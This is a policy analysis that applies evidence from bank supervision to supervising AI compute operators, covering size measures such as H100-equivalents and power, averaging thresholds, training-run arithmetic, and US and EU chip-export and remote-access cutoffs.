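The European Central Bank's takeover of supervision at large euro area banks provides evidence from larger banks, but these banks changed supervisors rather than just getting more attention from the same one. Ben-David and colleagues estimated that ECB supervision reduced bank assets by 7% to 9%, whereas the American banks that got extra attention did not grow significantly more slowly. *Banking supervision, monetary policy and risk-taking* (Altavilla, Boucinha and colleagues, 2019) used loan records from 15 European credit registers and found that ECB supervision reduced lending to very risky firms and increased it to firms that were keeping up with their payments. Some of the reduction in assets may therefore have been what a supervisor would want.

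Research across many countries is less encouraging. Rezende and Wu quote the economist Ross Levine, who concluded that giving supervisors stronger powers makes things worse in most countries, and leads to more corruption in lending, unless the country's political institutions are among the world's best. This finding concerns supervisors' powers rather than the hours they spend supervising, and comparisons between countries are hard to interpret because countries differ in many ways. Still, a government with weak institutions should not assume that supervising firms, including compute operators, would produce the results found in the United States.

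### How supervisors divide their hours

*Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021) models how supervisors divide limited time among banks. It fits the model to the Federal Reserve's internal time records for 769 bank holding companies with at least $1 billion in assets, from 1998 to 2014.

In the model, the chance that bank $i$ gets into trouble next year is

$$P_i = \Phi\big(r_i - \gamma(\log H_i - \alpha \log A_i)\big)$$

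where $r_i$ is the bank's own riskiness, $H_i$ is the hours that supervisors spend on it and $A_i$ is its assets. The number $\gamma$ measures how much supervision helps, and $\alpha$ measures how fast the hours needed grow with the bank's size. The function $\Phi$, taken from the normal distribution, turns the result into a probability. Because hours enter as a logarithm, going from 100 hours to 200 helps as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000 at a similar bank ten times as closely watched.

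Supervisors in each district have a fixed number of hours. They divide them to make the total of $W_i P_i$ as small as possible, where $W_i$ is how much they care about trouble at bank $i$. The best division is the one where the last hour does equal good everywhere:

$$W_i \times \frac{\gamma\,\phi_i}{H_i} = \Lambda$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the height of the normal curve at the bank's position, which is greater for riskier banks. $\Lambda$ is the value of one more hour of supervision. When a district is short of staff, $\Lambda$ rises and every bank in it gets less attention.

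A bank gets fewer supervisory hours when other banks in its district need more, even if the bank itself hasn't changed, and this gives the researchers a way around the usual problem. They also used the extra attention that each district's top banks get, and the tendency of small, sound banks to get few hours in the year after an examination. The three methods gave broadly similar answers.

Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that doubling the hours supervisors spend on a bank lowers its chance of severe stress in the following year by 2.3 percentage points, from an average of 5.3%. Severe stress means that the bank fails or gets one of the two worst ratings. The 2.3-point figure is calculated as if every added hour had the same effect. Since each further hour does less than the one before, doubling the hours would lower the chance by about 1.6 points. The effect also varies widely, from close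 to zero at banks with the best rating to about 8 points at those rated 3 or worse.

The estimate of $\alpha$ is about 0.6, so a $20 billion bank needs about 50% more hours than a $10 billion bank to be kept equally safe. Two $10 billion banks need twice as many hours as one, so keeping a few large firms safe takes fewer hours than keeping many small ones with the same total assets equally safe. In practice, hours grew almost in proportion to assets, because supervisors cared more about trouble at large banks.

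A bank rated 3 got nearly four times as many supervisory hours as a bank of the same size with the best rating. Even so, Eisenbach and colleagues think supervisors should have given risky banks more time if the goal was to prevent as many cases of trouble as possible.

### Is an extra hour worth more at a large firm?

The average bank with less than $10 billion in assets got 314 hours of supervision a year, about two months of one person's work. The average larger bank got 6,868 hours, the work of three to four full-time staff. One percent more supervision would be about 3 hours at the first bank and 69 at the second. If the two are equally risky, that 1% lowers the chance of trouble by the same amount at each, so an extra hour lowers it about 22 times as much at the smaller bank.

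But the average larger bank was about 55 times as big. If the damage from a failure is proportional to assets, an hour of supervision is worth about two and a half times as much at the large bank. The small banks in the data got into severe stress about twice as often, which narrows the gap. The case for concentrating on the largest firms depends on how fast the damage grows with size. If two compute operators store the same AI model, a theft would do equal damage at either, and by the same arithmetic an hour of supervision would be worth 22 times as much at the small one.

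After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about half and shifted supervision toward large banks. Supervisory hours at large banks rose by about 90%, while hours at small banks fell by more than 20% after allowing for their size and condition. Eisenbach and colleagues used the model to estimate what would have happened under other arrangements.

| If the Federal Reserve had... | Change in chance of severe stress, banks under $10 billion | Change at larger banks |
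|---|---|---|
| not shifted hours to large banks after 2008 | −1.10 points | +0.12 points |
| given no extra time to each district's top banks | −0.69 points | −0.11 points |
| ignored banks' risk ratings when dividing hours | +0.44 points | +0.20 points |
| had its 2014 level of staff from 2007 | −0.82 points | −0.58 points |

By these estimates, the shift after 2008 made large banks slightly safer and small banks considerably less safe. Even with banks weighted by assets, it raised the average risk of severe stress very slightly. The shift was worthwhile only if the damage from a failure rises more than proportionally with the bank's size, which is plausible for giant banks but which the model doesn't measure. The estimates are also counterfactual, so they depend on the model being right.

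The third row of the table matters most for designing tiers. If supervisors had set hours by size and ignored what they knew about risk, severe stress would have been about 3 percentage points more common at the banks with poor ratings. A size threshold can set the minimum attention a firm gets, but a supervisor who considers only size loses much of the benefit.

Eisenbach and colleagues also make a rough case for hiring more supervisors. They estimate that 1% more supervision would cost $47 million a year across the three federal agencies and save $270 million in bankruptcy costs. However, they apply the average bank's risk of failure to the industry's $19 trillion in assets, most of which belong to big banks that rarely fail. Weighting banks by their assets reduces the average risk to about a seventh of that level and the saving to around $40 million. That is slightly less than the cost,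 so additional supervisors would not pay for themselves unless preventing failures also protects the wider economy.

### What does not carry over to compute operators

All of these studies depend on outcomes, such as bad loans, profits and failures, that banks have reported in the same way for decades. Compute operators have no agreed equivalents. A stolen model or a smuggled shipment of chips may never be discovered, and closer supervision would probably uncover more of them at first, so the most closely supervised operators could appear to have the worst records.

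A supervisor could create its own measures of operators' precautions. Its staff could pose as customers with false identities and record how often each operator accepts them, or visit data centers and count how many of the chips on the operator's books are there. Nobody yet knows how closely these measures track the harm the supervisor wants to prevent.

Banks may also have more reason than operators to welcome good supervision. Making fewer bad loans saves a bank money, which helps explain how the American banks became safer without becoming less profitable. An operator that turns away a suspicious customer loses the rental income, and most of the benefit goes to other people. Operators would probably resist supervision more, and a friendly conversation with managers might achieve less. Protecting model weights is a partial exception, because an operator may lose a developer's business after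 a theft.

The economies of scale may carry over to cloud operators, since a large one can use the same security system at many sites and an examiner can review it once. But there are too few hyperscalers to repeat these studies on them.

The effect of supervision would be easier to measure among small operators. The Bank of Italy has too few examiners to visit every small bank often, so it chooses some of them for examination partly at random, and economists have used this to study what examinations do. A compute supervisor with too few examiners could likewise visit a random half of GPU resellers in the first year, then send test customers to both halves to see whether the visits had made any difference.

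## How large the operators are, and which measure of size to use

Bank supervisors can look up any bank's total assets in reports that all banks file in the same format. Compute operators file no comparable reports, so most of what outsiders know about their size comes from researchers' estimates and the financial statements of publicly traded companies.

### Who owns the chips

By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold AI chips with a total capacity of about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Fewer were in use, because chips take time to install. The total in use was about 16 million if the delay is three months, or about 12 million if it is six.

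| Owner, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of world total |
|---|---|---|
| Five hyperscalers together | about 14 million | 71% |
| Google alone | about 5 million | about 25% |
| Meta alone | about 2.3 million | roughly 10% |
| All Chinese companies | about 1 million | just over 5% |
| CoreWeave | about 760,000 | about 4% |
| xAI | at least 550,000 | about 3% |
| Everyone else | about 3.4 million | about 17% |

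The shares for the hyperscalers, Google, Meta and China come from Epoch AI. The CoreWeave figure is a rough conversion from the electrical capacity of its data centers, and the last row is the remainder.

Epoch AI found that the hyperscalers' combined share had risen from 63% in early 2024. Five standing teams could cover most of the world's AI computing capacity, which makes continuous supervision of the top tier fairly cheap. However, a supervisor could not rely on one chipmaker's sales records to find that capacity. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) attributes almost 4 million of Google's 5 million H100-equivalents to chips Google designs itself.

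These figures are also almost a year old. World capacity tripled in 2025, and in May 2026 Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. If that happens, about two-thirds of the capacity at the end of 2026 will have been added that year, and the shares could have changed considerably.

### CoreWeave and Nebius

Neoclouds usually describe their size in electrical power. Active power is the capacity of data centers already running, while contracted power also includes sites a company has signed for but not yet opened. One gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW).

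CoreWeave had about 70 MW of active power at the end of 2023 and 360 MW a year later, according to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*. Its growth since then has been even larger in absolute terms:

| Date | Active power | Contracted power |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 590 MW | 2.9 GW |
| December 2025 | over 850 MW | about 3.1 GW |
| March 2026 | over 1 GW | over 3.5 GW |
| June 2026 | 1.5 GW | about 3.7 GW |
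| September 2026 | over 1.7 GW | over 4.6 GW |

The December figures come from the annual report and the June figures from the company's second-quarter results (CoreWeave, 2026). The others come from Converge Digest's *CoreWeave Expands AI Cloud Infrastructure to 2.9 GW, Triples Revenue* (2025), MarketBeat's *CoreWeave Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* and, for September 2026, Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026).

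By September 2025, CoreWeave had signed for 2.9 GW but was running only 0.59 GW, so its contracts showed that it would probably pass 1 GW soon. But contracts are a poor guide to exactly when an operator will reach a given size. In the third quarter of 2026, CoreWeave added more than 900 MW of contracted power but only about 200 MW of active power. It had announced delays at a data-center supplier the previous November.

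Nebius, based in Amsterdam, is smaller but growing faster. Its revenue rose to $980.8 million in the third quarter of 2026 from $146.1 million a year earlier, according to the Russian trade report *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (ServerNews, 2026). Tech.eu's *Nebius sees profits leap, hit by data centre delays* (2026) reported that it has also had construction problems.

Revenue gives a rough idea of Nebius's active power. CoreWeave's revenue that quarter was about $2.3 million per megawatt of active power. At the same rate, Nebius would have had a little over 400 MW active. The true figure could be well above or below that, because the two companies have different customers and contracts.

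### The smallest operators

Little is known about GPU resellers. Epoch AI puts a significant minority of the world's chips in an "Other" category and has no full breakdown of who owns them. The "everyone else" row in the first table therefore includes mid-sized neoclouds, resellers, and companies that use all their chips themselves.

Chipmakers often sell to server assemblers, so even a chipmaker's accounts may not show where a chip ends up. Small private companies don't publish quarterly results.

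Subtracting the large owners' chips from the world total would not reveal the small operators, because the estimates for the large owners are too uncertain. Epoch AI's estimate for Google's own chips ranges from 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. The gap of 1.4 million is as much as 1,400 resellers would hold if each had 1,000 H100s.

A supervisor would have to find these operators directly. It could require every company that rents out AI chips to register, however few chips it has, and ask server makers for lists of their customers. Bank supervisors don't face this problem, because a bank needs a license before it can open.

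### Six ways to measure size

A good measure of size should be easy for officials to check and still mean roughly the same thing a year later. None of the obvious candidates does well on both.

| Measure | How officials could check it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Total assets | Audited accounts | Includes warehouses, cash and unfinished buildings |
| Revenue | Audited accounts | Changes with rental prices |
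| Number of chips | Purchase records, counts on site | Treats old and new chips alike |
| H100-equivalents | The same counts, plus published chip speeds | Actual performance differs from speed on paper |
| Active power | Electricity meters, utility bills | Newer chips do more with each megawatt |
| Largest single cluster | Site visits, network plans | A customer can link several sites |

**Total assets** work well as a measure for banks because a bank's assets are mostly its loans and investments, which are also what can go wrong. They work less well for AI cloud operators. Amazon's assets, for example, include warehouses and delivery vans. Even at CoreWeave, which does little except run AI chips, total assets track computing capacity only loosely. They rose 56% in the first half of 2026, from $49.3 billion to $77.1 billion, while its active power rose about 75%. About $8 billion of the increase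 came from the accounting value of its leases. Chips also lose value on the balance sheet every year, even if they work as well as when new.

Revenue can rise without any new chips. CoreWeave's revenue grew 42% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but its active power grew only about 13%. The company's managers said prices rose about 25% in July and another 10% later in the quarter, according to Global Data Center Hub. Revenue from renting out chips also doesn't include chips a company uses itself, so Meta might not count as an operator at all.

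Market value would be an even worse measure of size. CoreWeave's shares lost more than 40% of their value in about a month in the autumn of 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat*), but the company had just as many chips at the end of that month.

**Active power** is probably the hardest figure to fake, because the electricity company has its own records. But each megawatt supports more computing every year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI rented 0.2 GW of data centers in 2023, with a capacity of about 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 kilowatts each, and 1.9 GW by the end of 2025, with about 1.7 million, or 1.1 kilowatts each. At those ratios, an operator could have had about 500,000 H100-equivalents before reaching a 1 GW threshold in 2023, and about 900,000 two years later. For a hyperscaler, officials would also have to separate the power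 used by AI chips from that used by the many ordinary servers in the same buildings.

**The largest single cluster** is the group of linked chips that one customer could use for one job, so it is the best guide to whether an operator could host a big training run. CoreWeave's 43 sites averaged only about 20 MW each at the end of 2025, although some were much larger. But CoreWeave has its own network between data centers, built partly for work that spans several sites, so a cluster can include more than one site.

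H100-equivalents seem the best main measure. They adjust for newer chips, and officials can check them by counting chips. The supervisor would need to publish a speed for each type of chip so that operators couldn't choose one that suited them.

Officials could then check the count against meter readings. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole site draws roughly twice as much as its chips alone. An operator that declares 10,000 H100s at a site should therefore use no more than about 14 MW. If the meter regularly shows 25 MW, officials should ask what else is running. A low reading is weaker evidence of a wrong count, because some of the chips may be idle.

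### What averaging does to a fast-growing operator

Suppose a government applied the four-quarter average from US bank rules to compute operators, with a threshold of 1 GW of active power. CoreWeave's average for the four quarters to June 2026 would have been

$$\frac{0.59 + 0.85 + 1.0 + 1.5}{4} = 0.985 \text{ GW}$$

On these figures, CoreWeave would have stayed in the lower tier while running 1.5 GW.

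The result is too close to be certain. CoreWeave reported the December and March figures as "over" 850 MW and more than 1 GW, and it rounded the June figure. Another 60 MW spread across the four quarters would have brought the average to 1 GW. The average for the year to September 2026 was about 1.26 GW, so CoreWeave would have crossed 1 GW on this measure by then at the latest, although its quarterly figure had already passed 1 GW by March.

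CoreWeave's active power nearly tripled in the year to September 2026. If a company grows steadily at that rate, its current power is already 42% over the threshold by the time its four-quarter average reaches the threshold.

The four-year average used in the European test for small banks would be far worse. CoreWeave expects to have more than 1.85 GW of power running at the end of 2026, but the average of that figure and the previous three year-end figures is about 0.78 GW. CoreWeave would therefore still count as under the threshold while running almost twice that much power.

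Data centers, unlike deposits, rarely come and go within weeks, so a large operator's size needs little averaging. A supervisor could use the latest figure to decide who enters a tier and averages to decide who leaves. Resellers that lease chips by the month may be an exception, since one big customer could briefly double their size, though the supervisor might still want to know who that customer was.

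### How small an operator could train a large model?

A 1 GW threshold sounds as if it would cover every operator that could host a large training run. It would not come close.

Consider a training run of $10^{26}$ operations, a figure that lawmakers have used to mark out very large models. The number of chips it takes is

$$N = \frac{C}{s \times u \times T}$$

where $C$ is the total number of operations, $s$ is the speed of each chip, $u$ is the share of that speed the chips achieve in practice, and $T$ is the length of the run in seconds. Training often uses numbers stored in 16 bits, at which an H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second, half its 8-bit speed. Suppose the chips achieve 40% of that and the run takes 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. Then

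$$N = \frac{10^{26}}{9.89\times10^{14} \times 0.4 \times 7.776\times10^{6}} \approx 32{,}500$$

At 700 watts each, these chips draw about 23 MW, or about 45 MW when doubled to allow for cooling and other equipment. An operator just below a 1 GW threshold could host 22 such runs at once.

Changing the assumptions can make the operator smaller still:

- If the developer trains the model in 8 bits and gets the same 40%, the run needs about 16,000 H100s and 23 MW.
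- If it can wait a year instead of 90 days, it needs about 8,000 H100s and 11 MW.
- If the chips achieve only 20% of their speed, the 90-day run needs 65,000 H100s and 91 MW, which is still less than a tenth of a gigawatt.

CoreWeave had 70 MW of power at the end of 2023 and revenue of $229 million that year. That was enough power for the 90-day run, although it was spread over ten data centers. At the other extreme, Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had about 500,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which could in theory finish the same run in about six days.

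Total assets would be just as misleading as power. CoreWeave had about $51 million in assets for each active megawatt in June 2026. At that ratio, a 45 MW operator would have about $2.3 billion in assets. The true figure is probably lower, because some of CoreWeave's assets belong to sites that are not yet running. A US bank of that size counts as a community bank and could qualify for an examination every 18 months.

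A threshold aimed at training runs would therefore have to be set at tens of megawatts. A 1 GW threshold could still make sense for a different purpose, such as finding the operators whose shutdown would disrupt the most services, but one threshold is unlikely to suit both purposes.

### What happens as training gets cheaper

Even a threshold of tens of megawatts would soon be too high if the computing needed to train a model of a given ability keeps falling, and it appears to be falling quickly. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than $10^{26}$ operations. He also wrote that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

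A rule that covered only training runs above $10^{26}$ operations would have missed some of the most capable models of 2026. A supervisor relying on outside estimates might not have noticed, because those estimates overstated the number of operations used to train the models.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a developer who needs 32,500 H100s for a 90-day run today could reach the same capability with about 5,400 in a year and about 900 in two years. The power needed would fall from 45 MW to under 8 MW and then to little more than 1 MW, so a modest reseller could host the run after two years.

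If a government set a fixed threshold of 50,000 H100-equivalents, an operator just below it could host one such run every 90 days now, about nine at once after a year, and about 55 at once after two. Industry growth would also keep pushing operators over the threshold. If every operator tripled in size each year, one with 20,000 H100-equivalents today would cross it within a year. The supervisor would then have more firms to watch closely, and firms below the threshold could still host more of these runs than before.

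The government could lower the threshold every year to keep up with better algorithms. If it cut the threshold by a factor of six each year, the threshold would fall from 50,000 to about 1,400 H100-equivalents in two years. The stricter tier would then include so many small companies that it would hardly separate large operators from small ones.

This weakens size thresholds as a protection against dangerous training, but size still matters. Kaplan describes computing as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. A developer runs many experiments before it trains a final model, and more computing lets it try more ideas. New frontier models will probably keep coming from customers of the biggest operators. Smaller operators are more likely to host models that match the frontier of a year or two earlier. Those models may still be dangerous if the earlier frontier models could already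 help with a serious attack.

### Who counts as the operator?

Before a supervisor can measure an operator, it has to decide which company the operator is. Several may share responsibility for the same chips.

| Company | What it usually controls | What an examiner could check there |
|---|---|---|
| Landlord | The building, and often its power supply | Locks, guards, backup power |
| Neocloud or other chip operator | The chips, the network, staff access | Chip counts, security of model weights |
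| Company that rents capacity and passes it on | Its own customers' accounts | Who the final customers are |
| AI developer | The model and its training data | Tests for dangerous abilities |

CoreWeave has mostly leased or licensed space in other companies' data centers, and it says in its annual report that it does "not control the operation of these third-party facilities". In some buildings, the landlord may control the generators and fuel tanks. CoreWeave reviews its landlords' security but says it cannot be sure that their precautions are good enough. An examiner who visited only CoreWeave's offices would miss part of what protects the model weights on its machines. CoreWeave has begun developing its own data centers, including a joint venture in New Jersey.

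Several hyperscalers compete with CoreWeave and are also its customers. Meta rents capacity from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave even though it owns more than 2 million H100-equivalents.

These overlaps make double counting easy. Suppose a landlord owns a 100 MW building, a neocloud fills it with chips and rents them all to a hyperscaler, and the hyperscaler rents them to an AI developer. If every company that rents out computing reports its capacity, the neocloud and the hyperscaler each report 100 MW, and the supervisor's total is 200 MW although only 100 MW exists. If only owners report, the hyperscaler reports nothing, yet it may be the only company that knows who the developer is.

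Ownership can be unclear. Epoch AI notes that a technology company may share ownership of its chips with a data-center developer or outside investors, often through a company set up for the purpose. Some of xAI's data centers work this way, and Meta's planned Hyperion site will too. Epoch AI assigns such chips to the technology company without applying strict legal tests. That approach suits research, but a supervisor would need one that could survive a challenge in court.

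Chips can also serve as collateral for loans. CoreWeave had about $47 billion of debt in September 2026, and Wheatley reports that yields on some of its bonds had recently exceeded 16%, a sign that investors saw a real risk of default. If an operator defaulted, its lenders might take the chips and sell them quickly to the highest bidder.

A single contract can change a company's role. xAI, which is now part of SpaceX, built its Colossus 1 data center in Memphis to train its own models. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of it, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, a direct competitor. This made xAI one of the larger providers of rented AI computing, though it had added no chips. A measure based on what each company owns would have shown no change, even though xAI now had a duty to protect another company's model.

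Models also run on machines that their developers' totals don't include. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own chips for its cloud customers. Epoch AI estimates that counting this capacity would add around 25% to OpenAI's total computing capacity, and notes that OpenAI does not have operational control over it. If thieves copied the model weights from one of those machines, it would be a failure of Microsoft's security.

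The most practical rule would probably assign chips to the company that can switch them off and cut off a customer, whether it owns or leases them. In the 100 MW example, that company is the neocloud, so the supervisor would count the chips once. The hyperscaler would separately report the same capacity as passed on to others, and would have to verify its own customers. A reseller with no chips of its own could still be large enough for close supervision if it controlled access to enough computing.

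## Cloud and chip rules that already use size cutoffs

Several governments have used size cutoffs in rules for AI chips and cloud companies, but none uses one to decide how often examiners visit a compute operator. In the United States, the cutoffs have mostly determined who must file a report or get an export license. The European Union has come closer to bank practice, because its cybersecurity rules require closer checks of large cloud providers than of small ones.

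The main cutoffs differ greatly in size. The table converts each to a rough number of Nvidia H100 chips. Points of processing performance are a US measure of chip speed, and an H100 scores about 15,800. The GB300 is a newer Nvidia product that is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit calculations.

| Rule or proposal | Cutoff | Rough number of H100s | What changes above it | Status in early December 2026 |
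|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, October 2023 | $10^{20}$ operations per second in one cluster | 50,000 | Owner reports the cluster to the government | Ended January 2025 |
| US chip export rule, January 2025 | 26.9 million points per buyer per year | 1,700 | Exporter needs a license | Never in use, formally ended November 2026 |
| US draft, March 2026 | 1,000 GB300s | 2,500 | Stricter review | Withdrawn March 2026 |
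| Same draft | 200,000 GB300s | 500,000 | Host government must take part | Withdrawn March 2026 |
| US remote access rule, November 2026 | 12 million points supplied to companies from China and certain other countries | 760 | Supplier needs a license | In force |
| Draft treaty, 2025 | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | Monitoring | Researchers' proposal |
| EU NIS2 directive | 250 staff, or over €50 million in revenue and €43 million in assets | 4,500 | Regular checks instead of checks after trouble | In force |

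### Reports on the biggest clusters

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI told the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster to report its location and computing power. The order counted a cluster as large if its machines were in a single data center, had very fast connections to one another, and could in theory perform $10^{20}$ operations per second for training AI.

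The order did not specify the numerical precision of those operations. The cutoff is about 50,500 H100s if they use 8-bit numbers and about 101,000 if they use 16-bit numbers, so an owner of 70,000 H100s could have argued either that it was above the cutoff or that it was below it.

The order also required developers to report any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations. A cluster exactly at the cutoff, working at 40% of its theoretical speed, would finish such a run in

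$$\frac{10^{26}}{0.4 \times 10^{20}} = 2.5 \times 10^{6} \text{ seconds, or about 29 days}$$

A somewhat smaller cluster would take a few weeks longer. Its operator would have had nothing to report, but the customer would have. Because the cutoff applied to each cluster separately, a company with ten clusters of 40,000 H100s in different places could have owned 400,000 chips without reporting any of them.

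In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making these reports quarterly and estimated that at most 15 companies would have to file them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department finished the rule.

### The small-order exception of January 2025

A week before Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, issued a much broader rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It would have required exporters to get a license to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions for low-risk buyers and small orders.

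The rule first sorted buyers by country. Companies based in 18 partner countries, such as Japan and Germany, could generally buy chips without a license if they certified that they met certain conditions. The rule kept the existing strict controls on China and other countries under US arms embargoes. For buyers everywhere else, the treatment depended on the amount of computing power.

The unit was total processing performance, often shortened to TPP. It multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number the chip works with. If a chip can work in several formats, the highest result counts. For an H100,

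$$\text{TPP} = 1{,}979 \times 8 = 15{,}832$$

The small-order exception let a buyer receive up to 26.9 million points in a calendar year without a license:

$$\frac{26{,}900{,}000}{15{,}832} \approx 1{,}700 \text{ H100s}$$

The exception let each buyer receive up to 1,700 H100s per calendar year, though the exporter still had to notify the Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau said the exception covered quantities well below what it takes to train the most advanced models. That was true at the time, since 1,700 H100s running at 40% of their theoretical speed would need almost five years to perform $10^{26}$ operations. But the limit reset each January, so a buyer could have taken 1,700 chips in December and another 1,700 a month later. Twenty apparently unrelated buyers could together have received 34,000 in one year, enough to finish the same run in 90 days.

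Above the exception's limit, exporters needed a license, and each country had an allocation for 2025 to 2027 of 790 million points, or about 50,000 H100s. A company that wanted more could apply to become a "validated end user" by agreeing to security measures that officials could verify. A data-center company that accepted these checks would have gained access to far more chips, so it had a reason to seek supervision rather than avoid it. A bank that crosses a threshold, by contrast, gets more supervision and little in return.

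The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents US chip companies, objected that the rule covered many ordinary products regardless of their use or the size of the cluster, and that it also covered older, less advanced chips already in use around the world (SIA, 2025). The small-order exception addresses part of this complaint, but suppliers would still have had to do paperwork for small buyers.

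The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, so nobody knows whether buyers would have kept their orders just under 1,700 chips, as some banks keep their assets just under a threshold.

### A draft that lasted about a week

In early March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026) reported that Commerce officials had drafted a new rule requiring US permission for virtually all AI chip exports. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Mulls Tiered AI Chip Export Rules* (2026) summarizes what Bloomberg and Reuters learned about its tiers:

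- Up to 1,000 GB300s, the review would have been fairly simple, and some shipments could have been exempt.
- A foreign company seeking up to 100,000 chips might have needed assurances from its government to the US government.
- Above 200,000 GB300s owned by one company in one country, the host government would have had to join the approval process, make strict security commitments and invest in American AI infrastructure.

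US export officials might also have inspected installations of close to 200,000 chips on site. No other US chip proposal has come as close to the bank model of sending examiners to the biggest firms. Few companies would have reached the top tier. According to TrendForce, the British neocloud Nscale planned to supply Microsoft with roughly 200,000 chips, but across four sites in the United States and Europe, so it might not have reached the cutoff in any one country.

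An exemption would have required the chipmaker to monitor the chips after export and the buyer to run software that prevented anyone from linking them into a large cluster. The software requirement addresses a weakness of the 2025 exception, because chips from many small orders are less useful for training if nobody can combine them. It would work only if the software were hard to remove.

The department withdrew the draft on March 13, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). An official said the discussions about it were preliminary.

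### The remote access rule of November 2026

The next major rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is much narrower. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center that will rent a "significant" volume of computing to companies based in China, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes. It took effect on November 19, 2026, and formally ended the January 2025 rule.

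*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the bureau had held since 2009 that export controls did not cover computing capacity provided through the cloud. A Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could therefore rent them in another country. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that a Shanghai company had gained access this way to about 2,300 advanced Nvidia chips at a data center in Indonesia.

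"Significant" means more than 12 million points of total processing performance (TPP), or about 760 H100s. About 200 B300s, the chips used in the GB300, also reach that threshold, because each scores about 60,000 points. That score comes from 4-bit work, at which the B300 is especially fast. In 8-bit work, 200 B300s equal about 500 H100s, and they would also deliver less than the score suggests when training a model with 16-bit numbers. A supervisor that defined tiers in TPP would therefore treat some operators as larger than they are for the work it cares about.

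The cutoff measures how much computing goes to certain customers, not the operator's size. A hyperscaler with a million chips is below the cutoff if it rents 100 H100s to Chinese companies, but a small cloud company that rents all of its 800 H100s to them is above it, although its site may use little more than 1 MW. This suits a rule aimed at a particular kind of customer, and it covers small operators that a cutoff based on total capacity would miss.

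This number of chips is low for training. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 760 H100s would take more than ten years to perform $10^{26}$ operations. But if algorithms keep becoming six times as efficient each year, a developer could reach the same capability on those chips in about three and a half months by late 2028, so the cutoff may be about right in two years even though it looks very strict now.

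Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), another law firm's alert, explains that the 12 million points can be in one data center or spread across "linked" data centers, which share work and copy data as a single system. The license requirement also applies if a data center starts serving these customers after it has bought its chips, so an operator has to keep checking its position after the purchase. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether officials might count those sites together, and whether to separate the computing that serves Chinese customers from the rest. The advice came out on the day the rule took effect, which shows how quickly companies look at where a cutoff falls.

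Operators that were already above the cutoff have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license. The bureau is accepting comments until January 19, so the figure could still change. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those that pick products for online shoppers, are exempt.

A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk that someone will pass them on. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if the required reports are filed, which must happen monthly according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). Neither the license requirement nor the exemption depends on company size, so a small American reseller in Malaysia gets easier treatment than a large Malaysian telephone company.

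The rule also leaves out some rented computing. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad.

### Suppliers with a cutoff of zero

Chip sellers have already gone further than the government. Before the rule, Nvidia told its cloud partners that at least 51% of their business had to be non-Chinese. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported this limit in early November.

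After the rule took effect, sellers of Nvidia chips told neoclouds they would supply no chips if any of the capacity was rented to Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

Nvidia's limit applied to the share of an operator's business that came from Chinese companies. A neocloud with 100,000 chips could have rented 49,000 to them and stayed within the limit, while one with 200 chips would have broken it by renting out 110. The sellers' new condition, a complete ban, treats both the same and is stricter than the law, which allows about 760 H100s without a license. A seller earns little from a small neocloud and could face penalties if the neocloud misleads it, so a ban is the seller's cheapest policy.

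Banks have often done the same under money-laundering rules, closing the accounts of whole categories of customers instead of judging each one. Compute supervision could have a similar side effect if suppliers that expect trouble over small operators refuse to deal with honest ones too. Stan reports that thousands of B300s have gone up for sale since the rule took effect, and that B300 rental prices fell about 7% in a month.

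### Who has to know the customer

Several proposals since 2023 would have required compute providers to verify their customers' identities, as banks must. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed checks on customers who rent enough computing to develop frontier models. The government would set the cutoff and update it as technology changed. Most customers and most small providers would be well below it.

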